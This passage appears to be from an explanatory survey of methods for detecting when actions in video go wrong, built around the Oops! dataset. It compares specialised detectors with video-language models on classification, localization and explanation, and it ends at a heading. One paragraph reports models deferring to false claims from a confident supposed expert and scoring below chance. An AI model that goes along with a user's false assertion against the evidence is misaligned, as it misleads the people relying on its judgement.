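The Oops! project page by Epstein and colleagues is still online. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has a copy of the videos for users who share their contact information and accept a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. According to the notice there, the distributors do not own the copyright in the videos, which came from compilations of other people's footage. Qualcomm now distributes Something-Something and offers it for research. University researchers can therefore use both datasets fairly easily, but a company training a commercial household robot on either would need permission beyond these licences, and for Oops! it would have to find out who could grant it.

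## How does a trained detector find the moment an action goes wrong?

Most detectors trained on Oops! classify windows of video and take the onset of failure to be the point where the class changes, rather than searching for it directly. Epstein and colleagues established this approach when they released the dataset, along with three tasks that later researchers have largely kept.

In *classification*, the detector labels a one-second window as intentional, transitional or unintentional. In *localization*, it takes the whole video and predicts when the action starts to go wrong. In *anticipation*, it uses one window to predict the class of the window 1.5 seconds later. For the coffee clip, it might predict from footage of the person turning round with the pot that something is about to go wrong.

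### From frames to a timestamp

The detector receives each one-second window of video as 16 frames. A neural network called a *video encoder* condenses them into a few hundred numbers, known as features, that summarise what the frames show and how it moves. Epstein and colleagues used ResNet3D-18, a fairly small encoder that can pick up motion because it processes all 16 frames together. A final layer converts the features into three scores, one for each class. The detector then moves forward a quarter of a second and repeats the process. After scoring every window, it gives the middle of the one with the highest transitional score as the onset.

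The table shows invented scores for six windows of the 8-second coffee clip, in which the elbow hits the mug at 5.1 seconds.

| Window | Midpoint | Intentional | Transitional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 s | 3.5 s | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4.25 to 5.25 s | 4.75 s | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4.5 to 5.5 s | 5.0 s | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 4.75 to 5.75 s | 5.25 s | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
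| 5.0 to 6.0 s | 5.5 s | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 6.5 to 7.5 s | 7.0 s | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The transitional score peaks at 0.58, so the detector outputs 5.25 seconds. This is 0.15 seconds after the elbow hits the mug and counts as correct at either tolerance, even though the detector misclassifies the window starting at 4.25 seconds. That window contains the collision but consists mostly of ordinary movement.

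A detector can classify most windows correctly and still localize the onset poorly. Suppose the person jerks the pot upright at about 2 seconds to stop pouring, and the window from 1.75 to 2.75 seconds gets a transitional score of 0.60. The detector would place the onset at 2.25 seconds, nearly three seconds too early. If it got everything else right, it would have misclassified only two of the clip's 29 windows.

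### Learning from unlabelled video

Epstein and colleagues trained an encoder on the unlabelled clips using *self-supervised learning*, in which a network is trained to solve a puzzle whose answer comes from the video itself. Researchers then train the encoder further, or train only a new final layer on top of it, for the task they care about. The team tried three puzzles, each with a possible connection to intent.

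The first task was to identify a clip's playback speed. The researchers sampled videos at 4, 8, 16 or 30 frames per second and always gave the network 16 frames, so a clip could cover from about half a second to four seconds. A single frame doesn't reveal the speed, so the network has to learn about motion and how long things normally take. Both are relevant to accidents, since someone who lowers themselves into a chair probably meant to sit, while someone who drops into it suddenly may have fallen.

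The second puzzle was to predict the features of a clip from the clips just before and after it. The network had to pick the true middle clip from a set that also contained clips from other videos. The idea was that unintentional action often departs from what a viewer would expect, so a network that has learned to predict what normally happens in the middle should be good at detecting when something else happens.

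For the third task, the researchers shuffled three clips, taken half a second apart, and had the network identify the original order from the six possibilities. Accidents often involve chaotic or irreversible motion. Coffee runs out of a fallen mug but not back in, so its motion shows the direction of time.

Epstein and colleagues compared these encoders with one trained on Kinetics, a dataset of over 600,000 videos that people had labelled by action. They tested each encoder in two ways. In the *linear* test, they froze the encoder and trained only a simple classifier on its features. In *fine-tuning*, they trained the whole network on the labelled Oops! videos.

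Playback speed was the most useful of the three pre-training puzzles. After fine-tuning, the speed-trained network classified 61.6% of windows correctly, compared with 64.0% for the Kinetics network and 59.4% for one with no pre-training. Networks trained on the other two puzzles scored about 60%. In the linear test, the speed-trained and Kinetics networks scored almost the same, at 53.4% and 53.6%. With a tenth of the labelled videos, those scores fell by 3.5 and 1.6 points respectively.

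The puzzles differed much more in localization. The speed-trained encoder came within 1 second of a human mark in 65.3% of videos. Context prediction managed 52.0%, slightly below the score for always guessing the middle of the video, and clip ordering was well below it at 43.3%. The Kinetics network did best, with 75.9% after fine-tuning. The speed-trained encoder was frozen, so it is fairer to compare it with the frozen Kinetics encoder, which scored 69.2%. Training on labelled actions therefore added about 4 points over training on playback speed, and fine-tuning added about 7 more. A fourth human annotator scored 88.0%, well above the best network.

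The researchers also tested whether a detector could succeed from the amount of movement alone, by training a classifier on a histogram of the motion in each window. It reached only 44.0% in classification and 50.7% in localization, so the speed-trained encoder must have learned something more useful than the amount of motion. It may not have learned anything about intent, since information about how fast bodies usually move would also help.

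### Looking at the whole video

A one-second window can be ambiguous even to a person. A skateboarder in mid-air looks much the same before a good landing as before a bad one. Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction*, argued that the earlier puzzles used too little of each video, and they devised two that could use all of it.

One puzzle trained the encoder to give neighbouring clips similar features and distant clips different ones. This needs no labels, because adjacent moments usually belong to the same class while moments far apart often don't. The other puzzle was a simpler version of clip ordering, in which the network predicted which of two clips came first from their features. The researchers also trained a separate network to find videos with missed cuts and left those videos out of the pre-training, because both puzzles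 rely on each video showing one continuous scene.

With the encoder frozen, this method classified 60.9% of windows correctly and located the onset within 1 second in 70.5% of videos, slightly better than the frozen Kinetics encoder. It did particularly well when labels were scarce, reaching 59.2% with a tenth of the labelled videos, which was more than any of the earlier frozen encoders reached with all of them. Fine-tuning removed most of its advantage, leaving it at 61.9% against 61.6% for the playback-speed method.

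Zatsarynna and colleagues then tested how much the wider context mattered by limiting the "distant" clips to those within five steps. Classification accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.2%, but localization accuracy within 1 second hardly changed (from 70.5% to 70.7%). The rest of the video therefore seems to help a detector tell "before" from "after" but not find the boundary, probably because the elbow hitting the mug is a brief event that shows up in the frames around it.

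The ordering puzzle contributed more to classification, scoring 60.0% by itself, while the neighbour puzzle scored 52.3%. But that score may overstate how well the network recognises failures. Every Oops! video starts with intentional action and then goes wrong, so a network that can tell early footage from late will get many windows right whether or not it has recognised a failure. The same cue would be misleading on a video of somebody pouring coffee successfully. Zatsarynna and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of failures in Oops! is biased and that the clips favour particular actions and scenes.

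Zatsarynna and colleagues also got higher anticipation scores for the original models than Epstein and colleagues had reported. The speed-trained network rose from 56.7% to 61.5%, and the Kinetics model from 59.7% to 67.6%. Their own method reached 62.4%, which is 2.7 points above the published Kinetics score but 5.2 points below the re-evaluated one. The original paper also lists chance as 50% for anticipation, although a random choice among three classes would be right a third of the time. Scores from the two papers are therefore hard to compare on this task.

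### Simulating the signs of an accident

Duka, Kukleva and Schiele (2022), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Training for Unintentional Action Recognition*, designed their puzzle to look more like an accident. People who stumble often speed up as they try to keep their balance, and people who fall change direction. The researchers imitated such changes by editing ordinary sequences of frames in five ways:

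- speeding up the whole sequence by keeping every second, fourth or eighth frame
- playing it normally up to a random point and speeding it up from there
- playing it forwards and then backwards
- shuffling it
- dropping frames at random while keeping the rest in order

The network had to identify which edit, if any, the researchers had made. Training then went through three stages.

1. **Frames within a clip.** An image encoder, which had already learned from a large collection of labelled photographs, turned each frame into features. A second network, the frame encoder, combined the features of 16 frames into a summary of the clip. The edits changed the order or spacing of individual frames, so this stage taught the frame encoder about motion over a second or so.

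2. **Clips within a video.** The researchers left the frames inside each clip alone and applied the same edits to the sequence of clips. A third network, the clip encoder, combined the clip summaries and identified the edit. To do this, it had to learn how an action normally develops over the whole video.

3. **Labelled videos.** The researchers dropped the edits and trained the system on the three Oops! classes. The clip encoder now updated each clip's summary using the clips around it, so the score for any one window could depend on what happened elsewhere in the video.

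The third stage also added a *conditional random field*, a method for choosing a whole sequence of labels at once. Without it, a detector can label three consecutive windows intentional, unintentional and intentional, although nothing in Oops! training data ever goes back to being intentional. The conditional random field gives each possible sequence of labels, L, a total score:

s(L) = Σₜ [ T(Lₜ₋₁, Lₜ) + E(t, Lₜ) ]

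E(t, Lₜ) is the network's score for giving window t the label Lₜ, based on the video. T(Lₜ₋₁, Lₜ) is a learned score for moving from the previous window's label to window t's label. Training raises the score of the correct sequence relative to all the others, and at test time the detector picks the sequence with the highest total. A 29-window clip has about 69 trillion possible sequences, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without checking them all.

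For example, the window in which the coffee drinker jerks the pot upright might score 1 for "intentional" and 1.6 for "unintentional", while the windows before and after it each score 3 for "intentional". Suppose staying intentional earns 1 point, moving from intentional to unintentional loses 1, and moving back loses 2. Labeling all three windows intentional earns 3 + 1 + 3 for the windows and 2 for the moves, a total of 9. Labeling the middle one unintentional earns 7.6 for the windows but loses 3 for the moves, a total of 4.6. The detector therefore labels the jerk intentional. It still detects a real accident, because a long run of later windows also scores highly for "unintentional".

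The system classified 76.9% of windows correctly, compared with the 64.0% that Epstein and colleagues got by fine-tuning the Kinetics network. Some of the improvement could have come from the image encoder, which was trained on labelled photographs. But a version that used ResNet3D-18 and learned from Oops! alone reached 74.0%.

The system was 13 points better than the fine-tuned Kinetics network at classification but 3 to 4 points worse at finding the onset. It came within 1 second of a mark in 72.8% of videos and within 0.25 second in 42.8%, compared with 75.9% and 46.7% for the Kinetics network.

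Duka and colleagues suggest that the cause is the shortage of transitional examples. They count 18,069 intentional clips, 4,137 transitional and 19,679 unintentional, so only about a tenth are transitional. A detector could get every transitional clip wrong and still be right 90% of the time. Labelling every clip unintentional would score 47%. The early linear results of around 50% are only slightly better than that, though they are well above the 33% expected from random guessing.

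### Which parts of the system helped?

Duka and colleagues measured classification accuracy as they added parts to the version with the image encoder. A frame encoder trained on the labelled videos, without the editing puzzles, reached 60.9%. Adding the clip encoder raised accuracy to 69.6%, training on the puzzles raised it to 74.3%, and adding the conditional random field raised it to 76.9%. The largest gain came from the clip encoder, which lets each window's score depend on the rest of the video. This fits with what Zatsarynna and colleagues found.

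The edits worked best together. With the conditional random field in place, accuracy was 73.2% with no edits, 73.8% with only the changes of overall speed, 75.1% with only the remaining edits, which the researchers group under "direction", and 76.9% with all of them. Leaving out the speed-up from a random point lowered accuracy the most, to 74.7%. That edit may have mattered most because it most resembles an accident, in which normal action is disrupted at an unpredictable moment.

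The conditional random field helped mainly when it learned its own transition scores. Without it, the detector scored 74.3%. A fixed rule about which label changes were possible raised this only to 74.8%, and scores based on how often each change occurred in the training videos raised it only to 74.9%.

Outside Oops!, the conditional random field's preference for a fixed order is also a weakness. Duka and colleagues assume that accuracy would drop notably if videos contained several changes between intentional and unintentional action. If the coffee drinker pours again after the spill, for example, a system trained to find one permanent change would tend to label the second pour unintentional. The conditional random field also can't correct the result when the rest of the system has misinterpreted a video. In one failed example, a quad bike has run into the back of a car and the camera films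 the aftermath. The final labels form an orderly sequence, but the onset is in the wrong place.

### How much foresight does anticipation require?

The same system scored 78.1% in anticipation, slightly higher than in classification. When Duka and colleagues varied how far ahead the system had to predict, accuracy mostly rose with distance, from 77.6% at half a second to 79.3% at two seconds. They attribute this to the growing share of unintentional windows, which the system recognises more reliably. The share grows because a target further ahead is more likely to come after the accident.

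The coffee clip shows that only a small part of the task is predicting an accident before it happens. Of the clip's 29 windows, 23 have another window 1.5 seconds later. In 11 of those, the action is intentional and will still be intentional 1.5 seconds later. In another six, the elbow has already hit the mug. Only the remaining six, which start between 2.75 and 4 seconds, test whether the detector can predict the accident while the action is still going as intended. A detector can do poorly on windows like these and still get a high overall score, so 78.1% doesn't mean that the system would give a useful warning before 78% of accidents.

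### When the annotators disagree

The detectors described so far treat an annotator's mark as a sharp boundary. In *Probabilistic Temporal-Label Aggregation for Unintentional Action Localization*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues tried to build annotators' disagreement into training. Xu and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, extended the method in their paper on probabilistic modelling.

They replaced each mark, yₖ, with a bell-shaped curve over the video:

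pₖ(t) = exp( −(t − yₖ)² / 2σ² )

The curve equals 1 at the moment the annotator chose and falls on either side at a rate set by σ. A detector that places the onset a few frames from that moment is therefore counted as almost right, whereas with a sharp label it would be counted as wrong. If σ makes the curves too narrow, the combined label has several separate peaks, and if it makes them too wide, the label is nearly the same at every moment.

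Next, the researchers combine the three curves into a weighted average. In the version by Xu and colleagues, the middle mark starts with half the weight, and the earliest and latest marks with a quarter each. During training, they adjust these weights according to the detector's current prediction, doubling the weight of any mark that coincides with it. The boost shrinks as the distance between the mark and the prediction grows, and disappears beyond a set distance.

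In the fishing-net video, suppose the marks for the throw, the turn and the fall are a second apart, the set distance is one second, and the detector currently predicts the fall. The fall's weight doubles while the others stay the same. After rescaling, the fall's share rises from 25% to 40%, while the turn counts for 40% and the throw for 20%.

This lets the detector give less weight to a careless mark, but it is somewhat circular, because the detector's own tendencies help determine which annotators get more weight. If it tends to respond to dramatic movement, training will favour annotators who marked it. Both teams describe failures of this kind. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the detector picks the moment a man falls off a bull-like animal, while the annotators marked the earlier moment when the animal became uncontrollable.

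Even so, softer labels improved localization. With sharp labels, Zhou and colleagues' network came within 1 second of the moment the action went wrong in 69.8% of videos. The bell curves raised that to 71.6%, and the adjustable weights to 73.2%. Within 0.25 second, the figures were 38.0% with sharp labels, 38.4% with the bell curves and 40.2% with the adjustable weights.

Xu and colleagues added two more training objectives. One compared the stretch from the predicted onset to the end of the video with the stretch implied by the annotators' curves. The other predicted a single time for the onset and penalised errors less where the curves indicated uncertainty. Removing either objective lowered accuracy by 2 to 2.5 points. The full method reached 76.1% within 1 second and 47.2% within 0.25 second, 0.2 and 0.5 points above the fine-tuned Kinetics network. The two methods are effectively tied,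 since the teams tested them on different sets of videos.

Classification improved much more. Xu and colleagues report 81.6% accuracy, 17.6 points above the fine-tuned Kinetics network. Their network classified individual frames and carried information along the video, so the score isn't quite comparable to accuracy on isolated one-second windows.

### Comparing a failure with a success

A detector can also learn when accidents tend to happen in a particular activity, without learning what they look like. In *Unintentional Action Localization via Counterfactual Examples*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that failures in the skateboarding training videos mostly began between 1.6 and 4.2 seconds into the video, while those in the handstand training videos began between 2.1 and 6.3 seconds. A network could recognise a skateboard and predict an early time, which would often be wrong on the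 test videos because their timing was different.

They solved this by showing the network what would have happened if the action had gone well. They took the activity keywords from the Oops! descriptions, searched YouTube for each one and downloaded the top result. Three workers then checked the matches for errors such as "sleeping at the desk", which had paired a video of a person with one of a cat. This produced 3,004 videos of successful actions, one for each labelled training video with a usable description.

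The researchers then found the part of each successful video that most resembled the intentional part of the failed one, and joined what came after it to the start of the failed video. The resulting *counterfactual* clip might begin with one skateboarder approaching a jump and end with another landing it. Two copies of the same network processed the original and the counterfactual. Training pushed its predictions for the two clips apart while also teaching it the usual three classes. Because both clips showed the same activity, the network could no longer tell them apart by recognising a skateboard. After training, the detector needs only the original video.

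This method classified 82.6% of frames correctly with fine-tuning and 75.1% with a frozen encoder. Accuracy kept rising as the team added counterfactual clips. Going from 2,000 to 3,004 clips improved the fine-tuned version by 3.1 points. The team also reports locating the moment of failure more accurately than a Kinetics baseline, by 5.3 points with a tolerance of 1 second and 8.7 points with a tolerance of 0.25 second.

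Every counterfactual clip contains a join, where the person and the place may change, so a network could separate the two versions partly by detecting the join instead of the missing accident. Results were clearly worse when the researchers chose the successful ending at random instead of aligning it. This would fit with the comparison of actions being important, but a badly matched ending also makes the join more obvious. The method also had trouble with hidden movement. In a video of a child running under a quilt, it flagged the running as unintentional and missed the fall.

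### Later work and the current position

Other researchers have tried to give detectors more information about what the person was doing. A model by Epstein and Vondrick that also learned from written descriptions of goals reached 77.9% in classification. *Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, 2022) trained a detector without timestamps. The detector got only labels for the whole video, naming the intended and unintended activities, and had to find the stretch that best supported each label, with the intended activity first. Such labels are easier to collect than timestamps, and they also describe what happens in each part of the video.

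Xu, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Unintentional Action Localization With Language-Guided Intention Translation*, criticised earlier work for treating the problem as a yes-or-no decision about each moment. Their method uses language as a guide to the person's intention and aims to make localization transfer better. A reward learner would need transfer more than anything else, because household footage looks little like a compilation of fails. Newer systems also use general models instead of specially trained encoders. Abdullah (2025), in *UAL-Bench*, reports that a vision-language model combined with a separate language model predicted the onset of unusual events more accurately than video-language models did.

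No specialised detector clearly leads today. Among the older systems with directly reported scores, the best all date from 2022. The counterfactual method was best at classification, the probabilistic method was narrowly best at localization, and the system by Duka and colleagues was best at anticipation. The language-guided method is newer, but a fair ranking would require running all the methods on the same videos, and the table shows how much the older test sets differed. Classification improved by nearly 20 points between the first paper and 2022, while the best directly reported score for localization within 1 second barely changed.

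All scores are percentages. Classification scores are for fine-tuned networks, except that Duka and colleagues kept their image encoder frozen.

| System | Test videos | Classification | Onset within 1 s | Onset within 0.25 s | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, playback speed | 6,739 | 61.6 | 65.3 (frozen encoder) | 36.6 (frozen encoder) | 56.7 (61.5 when rerun) |
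| Epstein and colleagues, Kinetics | 6,739 | 64.0 | 75.9 | 46.7 | 59.7 (67.6 when rerun) |
| Zatsarynna and colleagues | 4,711 | 61.9 | 70.5 (frozen encoder) | 41.3 (frozen encoder) | 62.4 |
| Duka and colleagues | 6,739 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 42.8 | 78.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3,593 | – | 73.2 (frozen encoder) | 40.2 (frozen encoder) | – |
| Xu and colleagues, probabilistic labels | 3,593 | 81.6 (frames) | 76.1 | 47.2 | – |
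| Xu and colleagues, counterfactual clips | 3,593 | 82.6 (frames) | Kinetics baseline + 5.3 | Kinetics baseline + 8.7 | – |
| Fourth human annotator | 6,739 | – | 88.0 | 62.1 | – |

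## Can general video-language models recognise and explain accidents?

A specialised detector outputs a time. It can place the onset of failure 5.25 seconds into the coffee clip without representing a mug, an elbow or a spill. Video-language models produce text, so a designer could ask one what happened, why it happened and whether the person meant it.

Detecting a surprising event, describing a failure and inferring what the person intended are separate tasks, and a model can do one without the others. A magic trick is surprising but goes as the magician intended. Someone who pulls the front door shut with the keys still inside has failed without doing anything surprising. A model can correctly describe a mug falling over without identifying whether anyone wanted it to fall.

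### What the model gets to see

The designer supplies a video and a written question, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Most models process only a sample of the video's frames, usually evenly spaced. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, supplied two frames per second, each with its timestamp, up to 500 frames, to models that could not take video files. Their longest video runs 28 minutes, so the limit leaves one frame every 3.4 seconds.

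Suppose a model receives one frame per second of the coffee clip. The frame at 5 seconds shows an arm near the mug, and the frame at 6 seconds shows coffee on the counter. The elbow hits the mug at 5.1 seconds, so neither frame shows the impact. The model may well guess correctly that the elbow caused the spill, but the two frames would look much the same if a dog had bumped the counter instead.

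Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, measured this problem with simple animations in which a ball bounced off walls, a shape blinked, or a display switched from one state to another. They asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame per second, to count the events. It reliably counted up to 12 changes of state if they came no faster than once a second, but it could not reliably count even a single blink, probably because a blink doesn't stay on screen as a new state does. Accidents contain both kinds of event. When someone knocks over a drink, for example, the puddle lasts but the knock is over in a fraction of a second. A model with few frames should therefore be better at noticing that something went wrong than at explaining how.

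More frames help only partly. Sampling four frames per second raised the model's accuracy at counting bounces from 19.6% to 29.3%, but the score for how well its bounce times matched the real ones fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. The model may have confused frame numbers with seconds. Whatever the cause, a correct count was poor evidence that it had located the bounces. On real videos, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, gained 17.9 points when Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 10 frames to 500.

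### Current models against people

Guo and colleagues' test has 522 questions about photographs and silent videos. Viewers have to infer the answers, such as what happened earlier, what will happen next or why somebody stopped chasing a bus. Models answer in their own words, and another model checks that each answer meets every item on a checklist. People got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 44.6%. On the videos alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 51.1% and people 91.9%.

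People do so well partly because the researchers kept only questions on which every reviewer agreed, about 15% of the original set. This also means the models are failing on cases that people find clear. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without the images, so it did use them.

On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it ran as an agent that could use tools to inspect the material repeatedly. It took a median of 72 steps per question, which would be expensive for a designer with a million clips to check. The best combination of model and tools reached 59.3%.

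That test covers much more than accidents, whereas Vasileva tested six models on developing accidents. Most of the clips came from dashcams, though, and the question was when to give a warning. The models and three human raters saw the same five-second windows at six frames per second, so sparse sampling was much less of a problem. One measure compares risk ratings one second before the labelled onset of danger with those half a second after it. Counting ties as half, the human raters judged the later moment riskier in 73% of clips. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored about 6 points lower, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points lower.

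Some models warned too readily and others too late. A second before the onset, Claude Opus 5.5 would have warned in 57% of clips, compared with 25% for people. Half a second before the accident itself, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned in only 19%, compared with 84% for people. If used to filter household video, Claude Opus 5.5 would remove a lot of harmless footage, and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL would let most accidents through.

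Vasileva also used editing software to erase the other road user from 207 clips, to check whether the models were responding to the danger or just to busy roads. Warnings just before the impact fell by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. So the models respond to the hazard, though some kept warning even when it had been erased.

### Explaining what went wrong

In *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities*, Grover, Vineet and Rawat (2024) asked models why an activity had turned from intentional to unintentional. The models tended to invent explanations, though a more elaborate prompting method reduced this. Free-text explanations are also hard to score, because a plausible explanation can be wrong and a correct one can be worded in many ways.

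*Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues) introduced BlackSwanSuite, a 2025 test that adds multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which makes answers easier to mark. It uses 1,655 videos from the Oops! test set, each cut into the lead-up, the accident and the aftermath. In the Forecaster task, a model is given only the lead-up and predicts what comes next. In Detective, it is given the lead-up and the aftermath and explains the hidden accident. In Reporter, it is given the whole video and describes what happened.

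The wrong answers in this test are unusually plausible. An annotator watched the lead-up and wrote three guesses about what would happen next, then watched the aftermath and marked which guesses still held. After replacing the rejected guesses, the annotator watched the middle and checked the guesses again. Many of the rejected guesses became wrong options, so a model has to avoid conclusions that a sensible person reached from less evidence.

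In the coffee clip, the lead-up shows somebody pouring and the aftermath shows a puddle, so a natural guess is that they overfilled the mug. Inferring the most likely explanation from partial evidence is called *abductive reasoning*. The middle of the clip then shows an elbow and a mug that is full but not overflowing, which suggests that the elbow caused the spill. The model now has to give up its first guess. Revising a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it is called *defeasible reasoning*.

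The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 33% on the three-option multiple-choice questions and about 50% on the yes-or-no questions.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden middle, multiple choice | 65.1 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 90.0 |
| Hidden middle, yes or no | 62.4 | 63.2 | 59.3 | 85.3 |
| Whole video, multiple choice | 79.3 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 95.3 |
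| Whole video, yes or no | 60.1 | 52.9 | 55.1 | 92.0 |

Seeing the whole video improved GPT-4o's multiple-choice score by 14 points but not its yes-or-no score, which fell from 62.4% to 60.1%. The drop means little because the partial-video and whole-video tasks use different questions, but people improved in both formats. In multiple choice, a model only has to find the option that fits best. A yes-or-no question gives it one proposed answer and nothing to compare it with, so it can easily accept one that is nearly right.

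In one video, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and the ornaments fly off towards a woman. Every model picked the correct description from three options. But when asked whether the man had hit the woman as well as the tree, every model wrongly answered yes, even when given the whole video. This is a serious mistake for a system learning people's goals, because a man who hits someone with a pillow may well have been aiming at her.

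Poor perception explains part of the gap. On 150 of the hidden-middle questions, LLaVA-Video's score rose from 58.6% to 65.0% when the researchers added human descriptions of the lead-up and the aftermath. Adding a human comparison of the two raised it to 68.6%, which is still far below the human score of 90% on the full task.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on a sample of hidden-middle questions from 71.8% to 77.1%, but lowered its score from 75.4% to 71.8% when the model had the whole video. It sometimes reasoned from how things usually go, assuming, for example, that a garbage truck had collected the garbage when the truck in the video had malfunctioned. GPT-4o also scored about 10 points lower on events that the annotators had failed to guess before seeing the middle. Designers may need explanations most for these accidents.

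Predicting what would happen next looked easier, as human raters gave GPT-4o's forecasts 3.72 out of 5 for correctness and forecasts written by people 3.38. But many continuations are plausible at that point, so a high rating doesn't show that the model foresaw the accident.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and there appear to be no published BlackSwanSuite scores for the models of 2026. The gap may well have narrowed, but the results from Guo and colleagues suggest it hasn't closed, since the best current model was still about 40 points behind people on a different set of inferences.

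### Surprise as a signal

A model may describe an accident well but fail to identify when it began. In UAL-Bench, Abdullah addressed this by using one model to describe the frames and a separate language model to infer from those descriptions when the unusual event started.

Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKE-RL*, measured how much each new frame changed a model's expectations. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At each step, the model receives a written summary of the video so far and the last four frames, and it writes three short guesses about what will happen next. The system gives each guess a probability, shows the model the next frame and calculates the probabilities again. The surprise score, S, measures how far they have moved:

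S = Σᵢ P_after(i) × log [ P_after(i) / P_before(i) ]

Here i stands for each guess in turn. The formula is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it gives 0 when the new frame changes nothing.

Suppose the guesses for the coffee clip are that the person puts the pot back, picks up the mug or knocks it over, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A frame of the arm moving normally might shift these to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1, for a surprise score of about 0.01. A frame of the mug tipping might shift them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for a score of 1.4. The system takes the frame with the highest score as the moment of surprise. (For reporting, Ravi and colleagues convert the scores to a related measure that runs from 0 to 1.)

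The method could miss an accident if all three guesses assume that nothing goes wrong. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so a spill could make every guess less plausible without changing the probabilities much, and the score would stay low.

The basic method, SPIKE, needs no extra training. SPIKE-RL uses reinforcement learning to train the model to make better guesses. The model tries several sets of guesses on each video, uses the surprise scores to choose which frames to examine, and writes a caption from those frames. The guesses earn more reward when the caption is closer to a human one, so nobody has to label the correct guess at each moment. The trained model's guesses were more varied, which should make it less likely that all three miss the accident.

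Ravi and colleagues tested both versions on Oops! and on FunQA, a set of humorous and creative videos, each with its most surprising segment marked. The FunQA score is the time the predicted and marked segments share, as a percentage of the time either covers.

| | Oops!, within 1 s | Oops!, within 0.25 s | FunQA overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, asked directly | 9.6 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| SPIKE | 67.3 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
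| SPIKE-RL | 69.1 | 62.9 | 68.2 |
| Human | 88.0 | 62.1 | – |

Asking the model directly which frames were surprising worked much worse than always guessing the middle of the video, which is right to within 1 second about 53% of the time. Tracking expectations made the same model competitive, though somewhat behind the best specialised detectors at that tolerance. Some of SPIKE-RL's training videos came from Oops!, but this can't explain most of the improvement, because SPIKE did nearly as well without any training.

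There is reason to doubt the 62.9% result within 0.25 second, which looks as good as human performance. The system scores only eight frames in a clip of up to a minute. In an 8-second clip, those frames are about a second apart, so an onset at a random moment would be within 0.25 second of one only about half the time, which makes 62.9% hard to explain. Ravi and colleagues also report that random guessing scored 6.8% within 0.25 second but 2.6% within 1 second. That is impossible if both were scored the same way, since any guess within 0.25 second is also within 1 second.

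Even a perfect surprise detector would not reliably identify unintended actions, because deliberate actions can be surprising too. Ravi and colleagues also tested 48 clips from the television comedy *Mr. Bean*, using the laughter on the soundtrack to mark the surprising moments. SPIKE-RL located the moment to within 1 second in 78.7% of the clips, a higher score than on Oops!, although the actor performs the character's constant fumbles on purpose. FunQA also contains many deliberate surprises. Cutting every surprising moment from a set of household videos would remove clever solutions as well as spills.

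### Why the descriptions go wrong

A model can recognise an action without finding the contact that defines it. *Action Without Interaction* (Harari, Sidorov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 99 ten-frame sequences from Something-Something videos, each showing something make contact with an object or let go of it. Gemini 3 Pro named the right objects in 97% of the source videos, but it placed the contact or release within one frame in only 42.9% of sequences, compared with nearly 30% for random guessing. Two people averaged 81.4%. Giving GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked examples helped somewhat, but asking them to explain their reasoning generally didn't.

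The sample is small, but contact matters a lot in accidents. The difference between a hand slipping off a dumbbell and a person deliberately letting go may lie in a few frames around the release. A model that can't find those frames has to rely on what usually happens when hands are near dumbbells.

The researchers also showed the models sequences with hands and objects but no contact or release. People correctly said that neither occurred about 70% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL did so in 18.2% of trials, and the other models always named a frame and explained their choice. The prompt asked when the interaction ended, which implied that there was one. "What went wrong in this video?" makes a similar assumption, so a designer who asks it about every clip should expect the model to invent some accidents. It would be safer to ask first whether anything went wrong, and to test the prompt on many clips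 in which nothing did.

Models can also accept false claims from a confident user. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, paired videos with plausible but false claims from a supposed video expert and asked models whether the claims were true. Of the 12 models, 11 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and seeing the video made little difference to the answers.

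Expectations about how events normally unfold have a similar effect. Sethuraman and colleagues found that models described reversed videos as if they were playing forwards and reported steps that the researchers had cut out. Such a model might report that someone filled a glass with coffee when the video shows them missing the glass and walking away. Ordinary test videos hide this problem because they usually end as expected.

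The researchers distinguish evidence that a model never registers from evidence that it registers and then overrides. In Qwen2.5-VL, simple classifiers could recover some of the overridden evidence from the early stages of processing but not from the last ones. Changes to the later stages might preserve this evidence, but they can't recover something that was never in the sampled frames, such as an elbow.

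### Judging intent

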